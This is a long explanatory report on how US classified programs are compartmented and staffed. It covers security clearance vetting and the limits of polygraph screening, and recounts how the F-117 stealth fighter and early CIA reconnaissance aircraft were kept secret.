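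- **A front company**, which looks like an independent business but secretly acts for the program. It could buy the cold plate so that the supplier never sees the name of a well-known defense contractor.
- **A false program**, which attributes the work to a less sensitive project. Staff could order the jammer's parts as if they were for a weather radar.
- **A false reason for a site**, which explains a building, ship or test range. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship supposedly built for the businessman Howard Hughes to mine the seabed.

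Cover affects routine paperwork. The Department of Defense normally processes the main contract forms for acknowledged programs through its regular industrial security system, except when contractors have formal cover arrangements. Its security officials can also approve exceptions to the usual classification markings. At sensitive sites, government visitors have to consider whether their identity cards would reveal which agency they work for.

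A cover story takes more effort than silence because it has to match everything outsiders can see. For example, a company that claims to work on weather radar will make people curious if it hires experts in jamming. Security officers therefore check award nominations and performance reviews for details that could reveal the program.

### Leaving the program

When Ortiz finishes the cooling system, she no longer needs access. A security officer debriefs her, collects any program material and reminds her of the penalties for disclosure. The officer also explains what she can put on her résumé and whom to call if a foreign intelligence service approaches her. She signs an acknowledgment, and staff update the database. They also change any lock combinations she knew, unless other controls keep her away from the locks.

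The debriefing ends her access but not her duty of secrecy, which continues unless the government releases her in writing. If she refuses to sign, an officer debriefs her orally in front of a witness and reports the refusal, which may hurt her chances of getting access again.

Employees can lose access for ordinary reasons too. The Department normally debriefs anyone who is away from their usual post for more than 180 days, including people on medical or parental leave. This keeps the access list current, but an experienced engineer may have to go through the process again on returning.

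### Where compartments fail

Some people need access to multiple compartments to tell whether the parts will work together. Under Department of Defense rules, a person with access to an umbrella normally gets access to everything beneath it. The Department also grants some people access to large groups of programs, and gives holders of certain jobs access to all of them. These people can spot duplicated work and conflicting designs, but a spy can learn far more by recruiting one of them than by recruiting Ortiz.

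Suppliers can also infer links between programs that the government has kept apart. If three contractors order similar cold plates from the same small manufacturer, its staff may guess that the projects are related. The manufacturer's sales records could be useful to a foreign intelligence service even if none of its employees has seen a classified document. Spreading the orders among several suppliers would reduce this risk, but it would raise costs and involve more companies.

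A printed top secret page needs a control number and a list of readers, but the Department of Defense does not require staff to account for electronic files this way while the files stay on an accredited network. Security then depends on access controls, activity logs and someone who checks those logs. System administrators are a risk because they may be able to copy files that they have no reason to read. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator for contractors at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified files.

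The hardest weakness to fix is that people can infer secrets in other compartments from what they already know. Ortiz does not have access to the strength of the jammer's signal, which is top secret and belongs to another compartment, but she knows that the cooling system must remove 6 kilowatts of heat. Suppose she also knows that the transmitter turns 40 percent of its electrical power into radio signals and the rest into heat. The 6 kilowatts must then be 60 percent of the total, so she can work out that the transmitter uses 10 kilowatts and sends out 4 as radio signals.

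The cold plate supplier also knows the 6 kilowatt figure, and anyone there who guesses that the plate will cool a transmitter can make a similar estimate. Ortiz could disguise the figure by ordering a larger plate than she needs, but that would add weight to the jammer. A classification guide gives limited protection here because it mostly classifies facts one at a time, while an analyst can combine them. Officials can restrict unclassified details that point to a secret, but each new restriction makes it harder for engineers to discuss ordinary work.

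## How are people vetted, and does the polygraph catch spies?

Maria Ortiz, the fictional engineer, needed a top secret clearance to join MEDIAN BELL. Before granting one, the government asks about an applicant's past, checks the answers and judges how likely the applicant is to protect secrets. Some agencies and programs also use a polygraph, or lie detector. Scientists have criticized the test for decades, but many security officials still value it.

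### From questionnaire to clearance

Ortiz first fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is due to replace this and two other forms, all in use for more than 30 years. The government collected only just over 300 of the new forms from April to June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

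The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then does the background investigation. For a secret clearance, investigators rely mainly on police, credit and employment records. For top secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. A top secret investigation takes much more work, and in fiscal 2026 DCSA charges other agencies $5,890 for one, compared with $455 for a standard secret investigation.

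An adjudicator reads the results and decides whether Ortiz is eligible. Since 2017, agencies have used a common set of national adjudicative guidelines, which cover 13 areas of concern:

- **Loyalty and outside ties:** allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities.
- **Private life:** sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions.
- **Conduct:** honesty and judgment, finances, crime, handling of protected information and use of computers.

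Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. A large unpaid debt counts against Ortiz because someone short of money may be easier to bribe. It counts for less if a medical emergency caused the debt and she is paying it off. Adjudicators weigh her whole record, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

A special access program adds its own review, with the extra questionnaire and approvals that Ortiz went through. Any further requirements must not repeat work already done for the clearance. These requirements have mostly been polygraphs, yearly questionnaire updates, more frequent reinvestigation and limits on people with close foreign relatives.

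### How long it takes

Official figures for 2026 vary widely because they measure different things. The table combines the council's figures with those DCSA gave an advisory committee on contractor security, as reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

| What the figure covers | Top secret or other high-risk | Secret or other moderate-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June | 82 days | 57 days |
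| Whole process, fastest 90 percent, January to March | 148 days | 85 days |
| Whole process, defense contractors | 243 days | 197 days |

The government's targets for the whole process are 75 days for top secret and 40 for secret. Contractors spend more than half of their wait in adjudication, which follows the investigation. It takes 126 of the 243 days for top secret and 117 of the 197 for secret, so faster investigations alone would not get Ortiz to work on time.

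DCSA cut its backlog from about 259,000 cases in late 2024 to about 98,000 in January 2026, but the backlog has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council put it at 121,000 for April to June, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives over 152,000 for the same quarter, without explaining the difference.

Older figures on vetting times may also be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that average times for first-time top secret clearances lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruitment blog, reports that the GAO also found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

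About 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work on a preliminary decision based on partial checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Ortiz can't join MEDIAN BELL this way because the program requires a final clearance. Delays therefore affect special access programs more than most government work.

### Continuous vetting

Under the old system, investigators re-examined people with top secret clearances about every five years. An employee who got into trouble soon after one review might not face another for years. Continuous vetting replaces these reviews with automated record checks that alert security staff to new problems, such as an arrest or a suspicious financial transaction. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

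In February 2026, DCSA extended the FBI's Rap Back service to the wider contractor workforce (DCSA, 2026). The service notifies an agency when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file.

The number of alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, which helps explain the growing backlog. Everyone in the national security workforce is already in an intermediate version of continuous vetting, but the full version isn't due until fiscal 2028. The council rated progress on this part of the reform "poor", partly because of such delays.

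Record checks work best on behavior that leaves a record, such as debts or arrests. Investigators learn little from them about a disciplined employee who has neither but photographs documents for a foreign government. Supporters of the polygraph hope it can identify that person.

### What happens in a polygraph test

A polygraph simultaneously records breathing with bands around the chest, blood pressure and heart rate with a cuff on the arm, and sweat with electrodes on the fingers. None of these responses is specific to lying. Examiners assume that a lie causes fear or arousal, which changes the readings, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains.

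The session starts with an interview. Ortiz and the examiner discuss the procedure, her medical history and the topics of the test. In one method taught to federal examiners, described in a congressional study republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the examiner also uses her background to prepare questions that will make her anxious. The examiner then attaches the sensors and asks a short series of questions several times, usually with yes or no answers. There are two main kinds:

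- **Relevant questions** concern the subject of the test, such as "Have you given classified information to an unauthorized person?"
- **Comparison questions** concern something milder, such as "Have you ever betrayed a friend's trust?"

The comparison question is meant to trouble an innocent person. Almost everyone has betrayed a friend's trust in some small way, so Ortiz will probably lie or feel unsure when she answers "no". In theory, an innocent person reacts more strongly to this question than to the relevant one, and a spy does the opposite. In another version, the examiner tells Ortiz to lie when she answers the comparison question.

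The method can flag an innocent person or clear a spy. An innocent engineer may react strongly to a question about espionage because a wrong result could end her career. A spy can try to increase his reaction to the comparison question with what examiners call countermeasures, such as biting his tongue or doing mental arithmetic.

After the questions, the examiner compares the readings and asks Ortiz to explain any strong reaction to a relevant question. Many people then volunteer damaging information about themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

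A counterintelligence polygraph test covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and secret foreign contacts. A lifestyle test covers personal conduct, such as serious crime, drug use and lies on the security questionnaire. A full-scope test covers both. The CIA and the National Security Agency use full-scope tests for their staff, while the Department of Defense generally uses the counterintelligence test for its special access programs.

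### How accurate is it?

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the evidence on polygraphs after the Department of Energy began using them to test staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies and concluded that the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when people had no training in countermeasures and the questions concerned a specific incident.

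A National Research Council committee measured the polygraph's accuracy with an index on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of liars from truth-tellers. The median across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, which means that if researchers pick one liar and one truth-teller at random, the liar's readings will look more deceptive 86 percent of the time.

This probably overstates how well the test works on employees. In most of the studies, volunteers committed a mock crime and then lied about it, with little at stake. They knew exactly what they had done, but an employee who is asked "Have you ever revealed classified information?" may not know whether a careless remark at lunch counts. The committee found only one field study of real screening, and it pointed to lower accuracy. The committee also worried that foreign intelligence services could train spies in countermeasures.

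### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test works poorly when its target is very rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports for real screening.

Examiners must choose how suspicious the readings have to look before someone fails. A low threshold catches most spies, but raising it enough to protect most innocent people lets more spies pass.

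| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of the innocent. But 16 percent of 9,990 is a far larger number than 80 percent of 10. The share of failures who are spies is:

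8 / (8 + 1,598) = 0.005, or about 1 in 200.

With the high threshold, about 1 in 20 of those who fail is a spy, so failing is much stronger evidence of spying. But 8 of the 10 spies pass, so security officers learn very little from a passing result. Before the test, 1 in 1,000 employees was a spy. Among those who pass, the rate is about 1 in 1,245.

These results occur because spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 were spies, 4,000 spies and 800 innocent people would fail at the same low threshold, so five out of six failures would be correct. In the original workforce, a test that caught 8 of the 10 spies could produce only 8 false alarms for even half of the failures to be spies, so its false alarm rate would have to be about 200 times lower.

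Doctors handle a similar problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. No such second test exists for spies, and repeating the polygraph may not help much, since someone who is nervous the first time may well be nervous again. The committee therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee.

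The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false alarms, but it makes each result more reliable only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

### Ames, Montes and Hanssen

Three famous American spies are often cited against the polygraph, but only two of them took one while they were spying.

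Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, although he needed a second session a few days later to pass the 1991 test. Investigators caught him through his finances. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a government salary, and they eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

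Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her career at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which she joined in 1985. She passed a polygraph there in 1994, reportedly after the Cubans had trained her to beat it. Investigators identified her years later by comparing her travel and other details with intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph in that time, so his case reflects a lack of testing rather than a failure of the test. While looking for the spy, the FBI wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, and continued to suspect him after he passed a polygraph.

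The polygraph has also had successes. In 1995 Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer spying for Russia, did badly on routine tests, which helped start the investigation that led to his arrest a year later. These cases can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered spies have passed. They do show that trained intelligence officers can pass, and that a poor result can be useful when investigators follow it up with other evidence.

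### Admissions and deterrence

Many defenders of the polygraph accept that it can't reliably detect lies. They defend it largely because people who believe it works change their behavior as a result.

Interviewers quoted by ClearanceJobs describe the machine as largely a prop. People often confess before the examiner attaches the sensors, and some interviewers claim to see signs of deception whether or not the readings show any. Experiments offer some support for this approach, since people connected to a fake lie detector tend to admit more than people who simply answer questions.

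There is fairly good evidence that polygraph screening prompts admissions, but many of these concern drugs, petty theft or careless handling of documents, and a trained spy has the strongest reason to admit nothing. The admissions may help an agency decide whom to hire, but counting them doesn't show how many spies the test caught or how many admissions a skilled interviewer would have obtained without the machine.

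Deterrence is plausible but harder to measure, because nobody can count the people who decided not to spy. The National Research Council thought testing probably had some deterrent value, but Ames kept spying even though he knew the CIA tested its officers. Testing may also deter honest people from applying, and the council warned that agencies might lose skilled staff through false suspicion. According to a document list from the Federation of American Scientists, senior scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons, predicted in 1999 that testing at the Department of Energy would probably weaken national security.

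Overconfidence is another risk. Officials who trust a passing result may pay less attention to other warning signs, such as a colleague's unexplained wealth.

### Newer research

Assessments of the polygraph published in 2019 reached much the same conclusion as the 2003 review, a former CIA officer wrote in Defense One (2025). In one of the 2019 assessments, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar found that the quality of the research had changed little.

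Psychologists have also studied the concealed information test, which measures reactions to details that only a guilty person would recognize, such as the title of a stolen document. It avoids the problem of comparison questions, but investigators must already know what happened, so it is of little use for routine screening.

A simpler approach is to judge how detailed a person's story is instead of measuring their body's responses. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who relied on this cue alone judged truth and lies correctly 59 to 79 percent of the time. That is better than guessing, but screening 10,000 employees this way would produce thousands of errors.

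### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has used polygraphs widely to look for people who talk to journalists. By April 2025 the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense had turned to them, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). The Pentagon had already announced wider use of the tests in leak cases in 1999, and the Obama administration added a question about the media to the tests at several intelligence agencies, as the watchdog group POGO reported.

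The Pentagon's 2025 polygraph tests included Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They stopped after Patrick Weaver, a senior adviser, complained to the White House that he had been unfairly targeted, according to Salon (2025). That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan, not yet approved, to randomly test staff with access to classified information in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers.

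According to *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026), investigators questioned roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff in August 2026. They were looking for the source of news reports about the Iran war, including reports of a munitions shortage. CBS News described tests of several dozen people that summer, and two officials told the network that no one had failed the questions about leaks.

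The polygraph suits a leak inquiry better than routine screening because examiners can ask about a specific event and have fewer people to test. But suppose one of 50 people is the leaker and the National Research Council's error rates apply. With the low threshold, examiners would probably catch the leaker but also fail about eight innocent people. With the high threshold, they would probably fail no innocent people, but the leaker would have an 80 percent chance of passing.

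If nobody failed, the examiners probably used something closer to the high threshold, so the result does little to clear the group and gives investigators no one to pursue.

Courts generally do not admit polygraph results as evidence, and in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on them in military trials. But a test can discourage leaks without identifying a leaker. George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who founded an anti-polygraph group, argues that agencies have used the polygraph since the 1990s to frighten people out of talking to reporters, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. If he is right, the tests may also silence employees who want to report waste or misconduct.

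## How was the F-117 stealth fighter kept secret?

The F-117A was a single-seat attack aircraft that Lockheed designed to be very hard for radar to detect. It first flew in June 1981 and became ready for combat in October 1983. The Air Force did not admit it existed until November 10, 1988, by which time Lockheed had delivered 52 of the 59 aircraft on order. People called it the stealth fighter, but it carried no air-to-air weapons, and its pilots bombed ground targets at night.

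Much of the theory behind the F-117 was public from the start. The program kept secret that Lockheed had made the theory work, and how it had done so.

### An open Soviet theory

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a mathematical study of how waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. The Soviet air force neither classified the study nor used it, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on stealth. The US Air Force translated it in 1971. Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed's Skunk Works, then realized it could help him predict the radar echo of a whole aircraft.

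A radar sends out radio waves and detects those that bounce back. A flat panel reflects them much as a mirror reflects a flashlight beam. If the mirror is tilted, the beam goes off to one side, and the person holding the flashlight sees very little. A shiny ball always shows a bright spot because some point on its surface faces the light, and the rounded bodies of most aircraft reflect radar the same way. Lockheed built the F-117 from flat panels, or facets, angled to send most of the energy away from the radar.

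Some energy still scatters from the edges where panels meet. Ufimtsev's equations let Overholser calculate that part of the echo and add it to the reflections from the panels. Lockheed's program, Echo 1, could calculate in only two dimensions, so the aircraft had to be angular, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992). The later B-2 bomber gets a similar effect with curves. Lockheed also covered the panels with a radar-absorbing material that Smithsonian Magazine compares to linoleum.

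Engineers describe the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross section. For a given radar, the distance at which it can detect the aircraft depends on the fourth root of that number:

detection range ∝ (radar cross section)^(1/4)

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section because the waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. If a radar can detect an aircraft at 100 miles, cutting the cross section to a hundredth reduces that range to about 32 miles, and cutting it to a ten-thousandth reduces it to 10. An enemy who knew the F-117's exact cross section could work out how closely to space its own radars.

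### Have Blue and the start of secrecy

In 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, asked companies for proposals for a small stealthy aircraft. It did not invite Lockheed, one of the most experienced companies, because Lockheed's earlier stealth work was secret. Working for the CIA, the company had already cut the radar cross section of its spy planes about a hundredfold, but it was not free to tell anyone. To compete, Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's Skunk Works, had to get a letter from the CIA that let the company disclose a few details.

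Lockheed's engineers called their first design, a seven-foot model, "the Hopeless Diamond." In March 1976 the company took a 38-foot version to a test range in New Mexico to compete against Northrop. The model reflected less radar energy than the pole that held it up, so Lockheed had to build a less reflective pole, according to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development*. Lockheed won the contest that April.

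The work then became a black program named Have Blue, and the Pentagon moved its management from DARPA to an Air Force special projects office. Congressional investigators dated the program's formal compartmentation to 1977. William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, said officials saw that summer how far they could extend the technology. They increased spending on it tenfold and classified the program's existence.

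Lockheed built two Have Blue demonstrators, each about 40 percent smaller than the F-117. According to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*, the first flew on December 1, 1977, at Groom Lake, the Nevada test site better known as Area 51. The tests persuaded the Air Force to go ahead, and Lockheed received the contract to develop the F-117 on November 16, 1978.

By then, some information was already public. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article on stealth from unclassified sources, but he held it back at the Pentagon's request.

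### The 1980 announcement

In August 1980, *Aviation Week*, the *Washington Post* and ABC all reported that the United States was developing a stealth bomber. On August 22, Defense Secretary Harold Brown called a news conference and confirmed that stealth technology existed and worked. He did not reveal that Lockheed was building a fighter, and he refused to name any contractor.

Perry then listed what would remain secret, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980):

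- the techniques that made aircraft harder to detect;
- how well each technique worked;
- the characteristics of particular aircraft;
- the funding for particular programs;
- their schedules and dates of entry into service.

Brown said that the leaks had made denial pointless. The program's annual funding had grown perhaps a hundredfold, so many more people knew about it, and he wanted to acknowledge the program but keep the technical details secret. Reporters suspected another motive, because President Jimmy Carter was running for reelection and his opponent, Ronald Reagan, was attacking him for canceling the B-1 bomber.

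A House Armed Services subcommittee investigated and sided with the skeptics. It concluded in *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) that Brown had made the announcement to make the administration look good, and that official confirmation helped the Soviet Union far more than rumors did. Retired admiral Elmo Zumwalt testified that officials had told him Carter had approved the original leaks. Carter denied it, and the subcommittee could not establish who was right.

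The subcommittee's strongest evidence of a political motive came from Schemmer. Four days before the news conference, Perry offered him new information and seemed anxious for him to publish it by August 21, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to limit publicity. The subcommittee also argued that Brown's new line would do no good, but this was less convincing because the F-117's shape stayed secret for another eight years.

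### A remote base and an old jet

In the fall of 1980, Major Al Whitley, a flying instructor at Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas, had an appointment in the visiting officers' quarters. A colonel checked his identity card and asked whether he would stay at Nellis to fly the A-7, an aging attack jet. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, so he could not discuss it with his wife. He agreed, but a superior did not show him a picture of the F-117 until months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993).

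The cover story for Whitley's unit, the 4450th Tactical Group, was that it tested electronics for the A-7. The story was believable because outsiders could see the group flying A-7s. The jets also gave the pilots useful practice, since their cockpit resembled the one planned for the F-117. The group briefed its pilots on the secret program one at a time. Outside the unit, only one person at Nellis, a two-star general, knew its real mission.

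The F-117s went to Tonopah, a largely abandoned Second World War training base about 160 miles north of Las Vegas. Each aircraft arrived at night in the hold of a cargo plane. The Air Force built 54 hangars and housing for about 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. Most of them lived near Nellis and commuted on chartered airliners, leaving on Monday and returning on Friday.

They could not tell their families where they went. For five years, Whitley's wife knew only that he was away during the week and that she must not ask why. The two were watching the evening news in November 1988 when the Pentagon's announcement came on, and even then he could only nod.

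### Night flying and two fatal crashes

Until late 1988 the F-117 flew only at night, because anyone who saw it in daylight could have photographed its shape. Crews often waited until an hour after sunset to start work. The group flying it had no simulator or two-seat trainer at first, so the early pilots made their first flights in the aircraft alone and in the dark.

On July 11, 1986, Major Ross Mulhare took off from Tonopah in an F-117 at 1:13 a.m. The aircraft carried reflectors that made it visible on radar, and air traffic controllers thought they were tracking an A-7. About half an hour later, Mulhare died when he crashed in a canyon near Bakersfield, California. The Air Force closed the site and the airspace above it and spent several weeks clearing the wreckage. It also made local firefighters sign secrecy agreements, according to The X-Hunters, a group that researches crash sites.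 A second pilot died in an F-117 crash in October 1987.

Spatial disorientation was the main cause of both crashes, and the cockpit layout contributed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). Pilots lose track of which way is up more easily when they can't see the horizon, and Mulhare had just turned away from the lights of Bakersfield toward dark mountains. Secrecy therefore added to the danger by making pilots fly nearly always at night, although an aircraft meant for night attacks would have required a lot of night training anyway.

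The evidence that fatigue played a part is weaker. Mulhare had told a fellow pilot that he was increasingly tired and "just couldn't shake it," according to Check-Six, an aviation history site. He crashed early on a Friday, at the end of the working week. Tiredness was likely because pilots who kept normal hours with their families at weekends had to switch back to nights on Monday. The unit's commanders knew about the problem. In 1990 Colonel Tony Tolin said that pilots flew only once on Monday nights and finished early, because nobody could be sure how well they had rested. Fatigue is therefore a plausible contributor to Mulhare's crash, but his remark does not prove that it caused him to lose control.

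The Air Force later paid for an automatic system that returns the aircraft to level flight at the pilot's command. Lockheed delivered it in late 1990.

### Fake flying saucers

In the 1980s, an Air Force colonel gave the owner of a bar near Area 51 fake photographs of flying saucers. The colonel wanted local people who glimpsed a strange aircraft to think of aliens rather than a secret fighter, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025).

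The newspaper interviewed two dozen current and former officials, scientists and contractors, and reviewed thousands of pages of documents and messages. The bar story rests mainly on the admission of the colonel, whom the article does not name. He made it in 2023, after he had retired, to the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon office that investigated David Grusch's claims about alien craft. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the office had found fake classified material about extraterrestrials, but she did not mention the photographs in the statement the article reported. Investigators had not established whether local officers had planned such deceptions themselves or followed a central program.

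The office also found that, for decades, some new commanders of secret Air Force programs received a picture of a supposed antigravity craft during their read-in. Their briefers told them they were joining Yankee Blue, an effort to copy it. Hundreds of people may have believed this, and their secrecy agreements discouraged them from checking the story with anyone. The defense secretary's office ordered the practice to stop in 2023. Investigators did not know whether it had begun as a prank, a loyalty test or something else.

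The photographs may have misled some people in Nevada, but there is little sign that they helped keep the F-117 secret. By 1986 the national press was writing about a stealth fighter.

### The model kit and the missing documents

In July 1986 the toy company Testors started selling a 12-inch plastic model of the "F-19 stealth fighter." Its designer, John Andrews, had collected scraps of information for a decade. His sources included a 1976 newsletter item about Lockheed and a sketch from an airline pilot who said he had seen the aircraft near Groom Lake in 1983. Andrews estimated that the model was 80 percent accurate, according to a 1986 newspaper article reprinted in The Past Presented's *Little Plastic Pieces*.

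Testors' F-19 model was smooth and sleek, so it lacked the most important feature of the real F-117, its flat panels and sharp angles. Testors sold about 700,000 of the models, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Short (Very Short) History of the F-19*.

Congress took the model seriously because Lockheed had also lost track of about 1,400 classified documents, some of them since 1983. At a hearing that summer, Representative Ron Wyden held up the kit and complained that a toy company was selling what he was not allowed to see. One Lockheed employee had lost his job for taking stealth blueprints home to impress his girlfriend. In the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*, the chair of a House subcommittee said the Pentagon learned of the missing documents only when the subcommittee told it.

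The Pentagon withheld part of its payments to Lockheed until the company improved its security. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, said that investigators had accounted for all the top secret documents and had found no evidence of spying. He also said that no F-19 program existed, which was literally true because the stealth fighter was designated the F-117.

Mulhare's crash that July exposed more about the program. The *Washington Post* reported that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number, and the *Sacramento Bee* described the facilities at Tonopah. Soon after the second fatal F-117 crash in 1987, an A-7 crashed, and reporters discovered that its pilot was in Mulhare's unit. The unit apparently flew the only A-7s left in the active Air Force. Experts guessed correctly that the stealth pilots used them for practice, so the A-7s, which were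 meant as cover, helped outsiders identify the unit.

Secrecy also kept information from American intelligence analysts. In 1985 the intelligence agencies produced an estimate of how the Soviet Union might respond to stealth. It included a top secret drawing of stealth design features, which the analysts had copied from *Aviation Week*. The magazine's artist had guessed at the fighter's shape and got it badly wrong.

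### Cost and schedule

The Air Force published the program's costs in 1990, in the prices of the years when it spent the money.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Development | Nearly $2 billion |
| Procurement | $4.27 billion |
| Military construction | $295.4 million |
| Total | $6.56 billion |

The official price of $42.6 million per aircraft is a "flyaway" cost, which leaves out development and the base. Including those, the average cost was about $111 million for each of the 59 aircraft.

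The F-117 first flew 31 months after Lockheed received the contract and reached initial service in just under five years. Officials presented it as a model program after 1988, but the Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53 percent and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. To meet the date for initial service, managers also put off much of the planned flight testing, and Lockheed was still finishing the last test reports in 1992.

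Security caused some of the delay. New workers waited several months for a secret clearance. Meanwhile, Lockheed put them in a workshop called "the icebox," where they made parts that revealed nothing secret. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, said the clearance problem "held us back."

Lockheed saved time by using parts from other aircraft, including engines from the Navy's F/A-18 and brakes from a business jet. An open program could have done the same, so the fast schedule is weak evidence for the benefits of secrecy. In *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) doubted that many other programs could fully reproduce the F-117's circumstances.

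### Why the government disclosed it

By 1988 newspapers regularly discussed the F-117, but the Pentagon was still spending a lot to hide it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that officials could no longer justify the expense of total secrecy.

Secrecy also made the aircraft harder to use. Richelson recounts that the Air Force nearly sent F-117s to bomb Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal them. In its 1988 news release, reposted on the gaming site HarpGamer, the Air Force said disclosure would let it fully include the aircraft in its war plans. Disclosure also allowed pilots to fly by day, and the Associated Press' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988) reported that they began doing so within about a month. The announcement came two days after a presidential election, so the Pentagon avoided the accusation Brown had faced in 1980.

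The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War its pilots flew about 1,300 missions without losing an aircraft, and Serbian forces did not shoot one down until 1999.

The government released the details slowly. The official 1988 photograph showed the aircraft from an angle that hid much of its outline. Five months later *Aviation Week* published a grainy telephoto picture of its full silhouette, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. In April 1990 two pilots landed their F-117s at Nellis in front of a crowd, and their families saw the aircraft up close for the first time. The radar-absorbing coatings and the exact radar cross section remained secret.

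## How did the CIA hide the U-2, the A-12 and the Corona satellites?

Lockheed's Skunk Works and the Groom Lake test site had hidden aircraft for the CIA long before the F-117. The U-2 was a light jet that took photographs from about 70,000 feet. The A-12, its intended successor, flew at more than three times the speed of sound. Corona was a series of satellites that dropped their exposed film back to Earth. The CIA wanted to keep all three secret from the Soviet government and the American public. It hid the U-2 from the public for longer than from the Soviets, whose radar operators tracked the plane for almost four years before Washington admitted to the flights.

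### Paying for the U-2

President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U-2 in November 1954. He insisted on a civilian operation because he believed that a flight over Russia by uniformed Americans would legally be an act of war, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). The Air Force supplied engines, pilot training and much of the staff, but the CIA ran the project and its security.

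A 1949 law also let the CIA's director spend money without vouchers, the records that normally justify a government payment. With these unvouchered funds, the agency did not have to invite competing bids, so fewer companies heard about the project. Lockheed could buy most of its supplies without public bidding too, which saved time.

A less censored copy of the same history, also released by the CIA, gives the sums. Eisenhower let the agency take $35 million from a reserve fund for covert activities. Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 aircraft, a trainer and spare parts, but the CIA's lawyer held the company to $22.5 million because the agency needed the rest for cameras and life-support equipment. The project's manager, Richard Bissell, mailed a check for $1,256,000 to Kelly Johnson's home on February 21, 1955, nine days before the two sides signed the formal contract.

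Lockheed delivered the aircraft on time for $18,977,597, including profit, or about $950,000 each. That price excluded the engines and cameras. The CIA's historians also attribute the price partly to parts and tooling that Lockheed reused from its F-104 fighter. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, questions how much the two aircraft shared, in comments published in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013).

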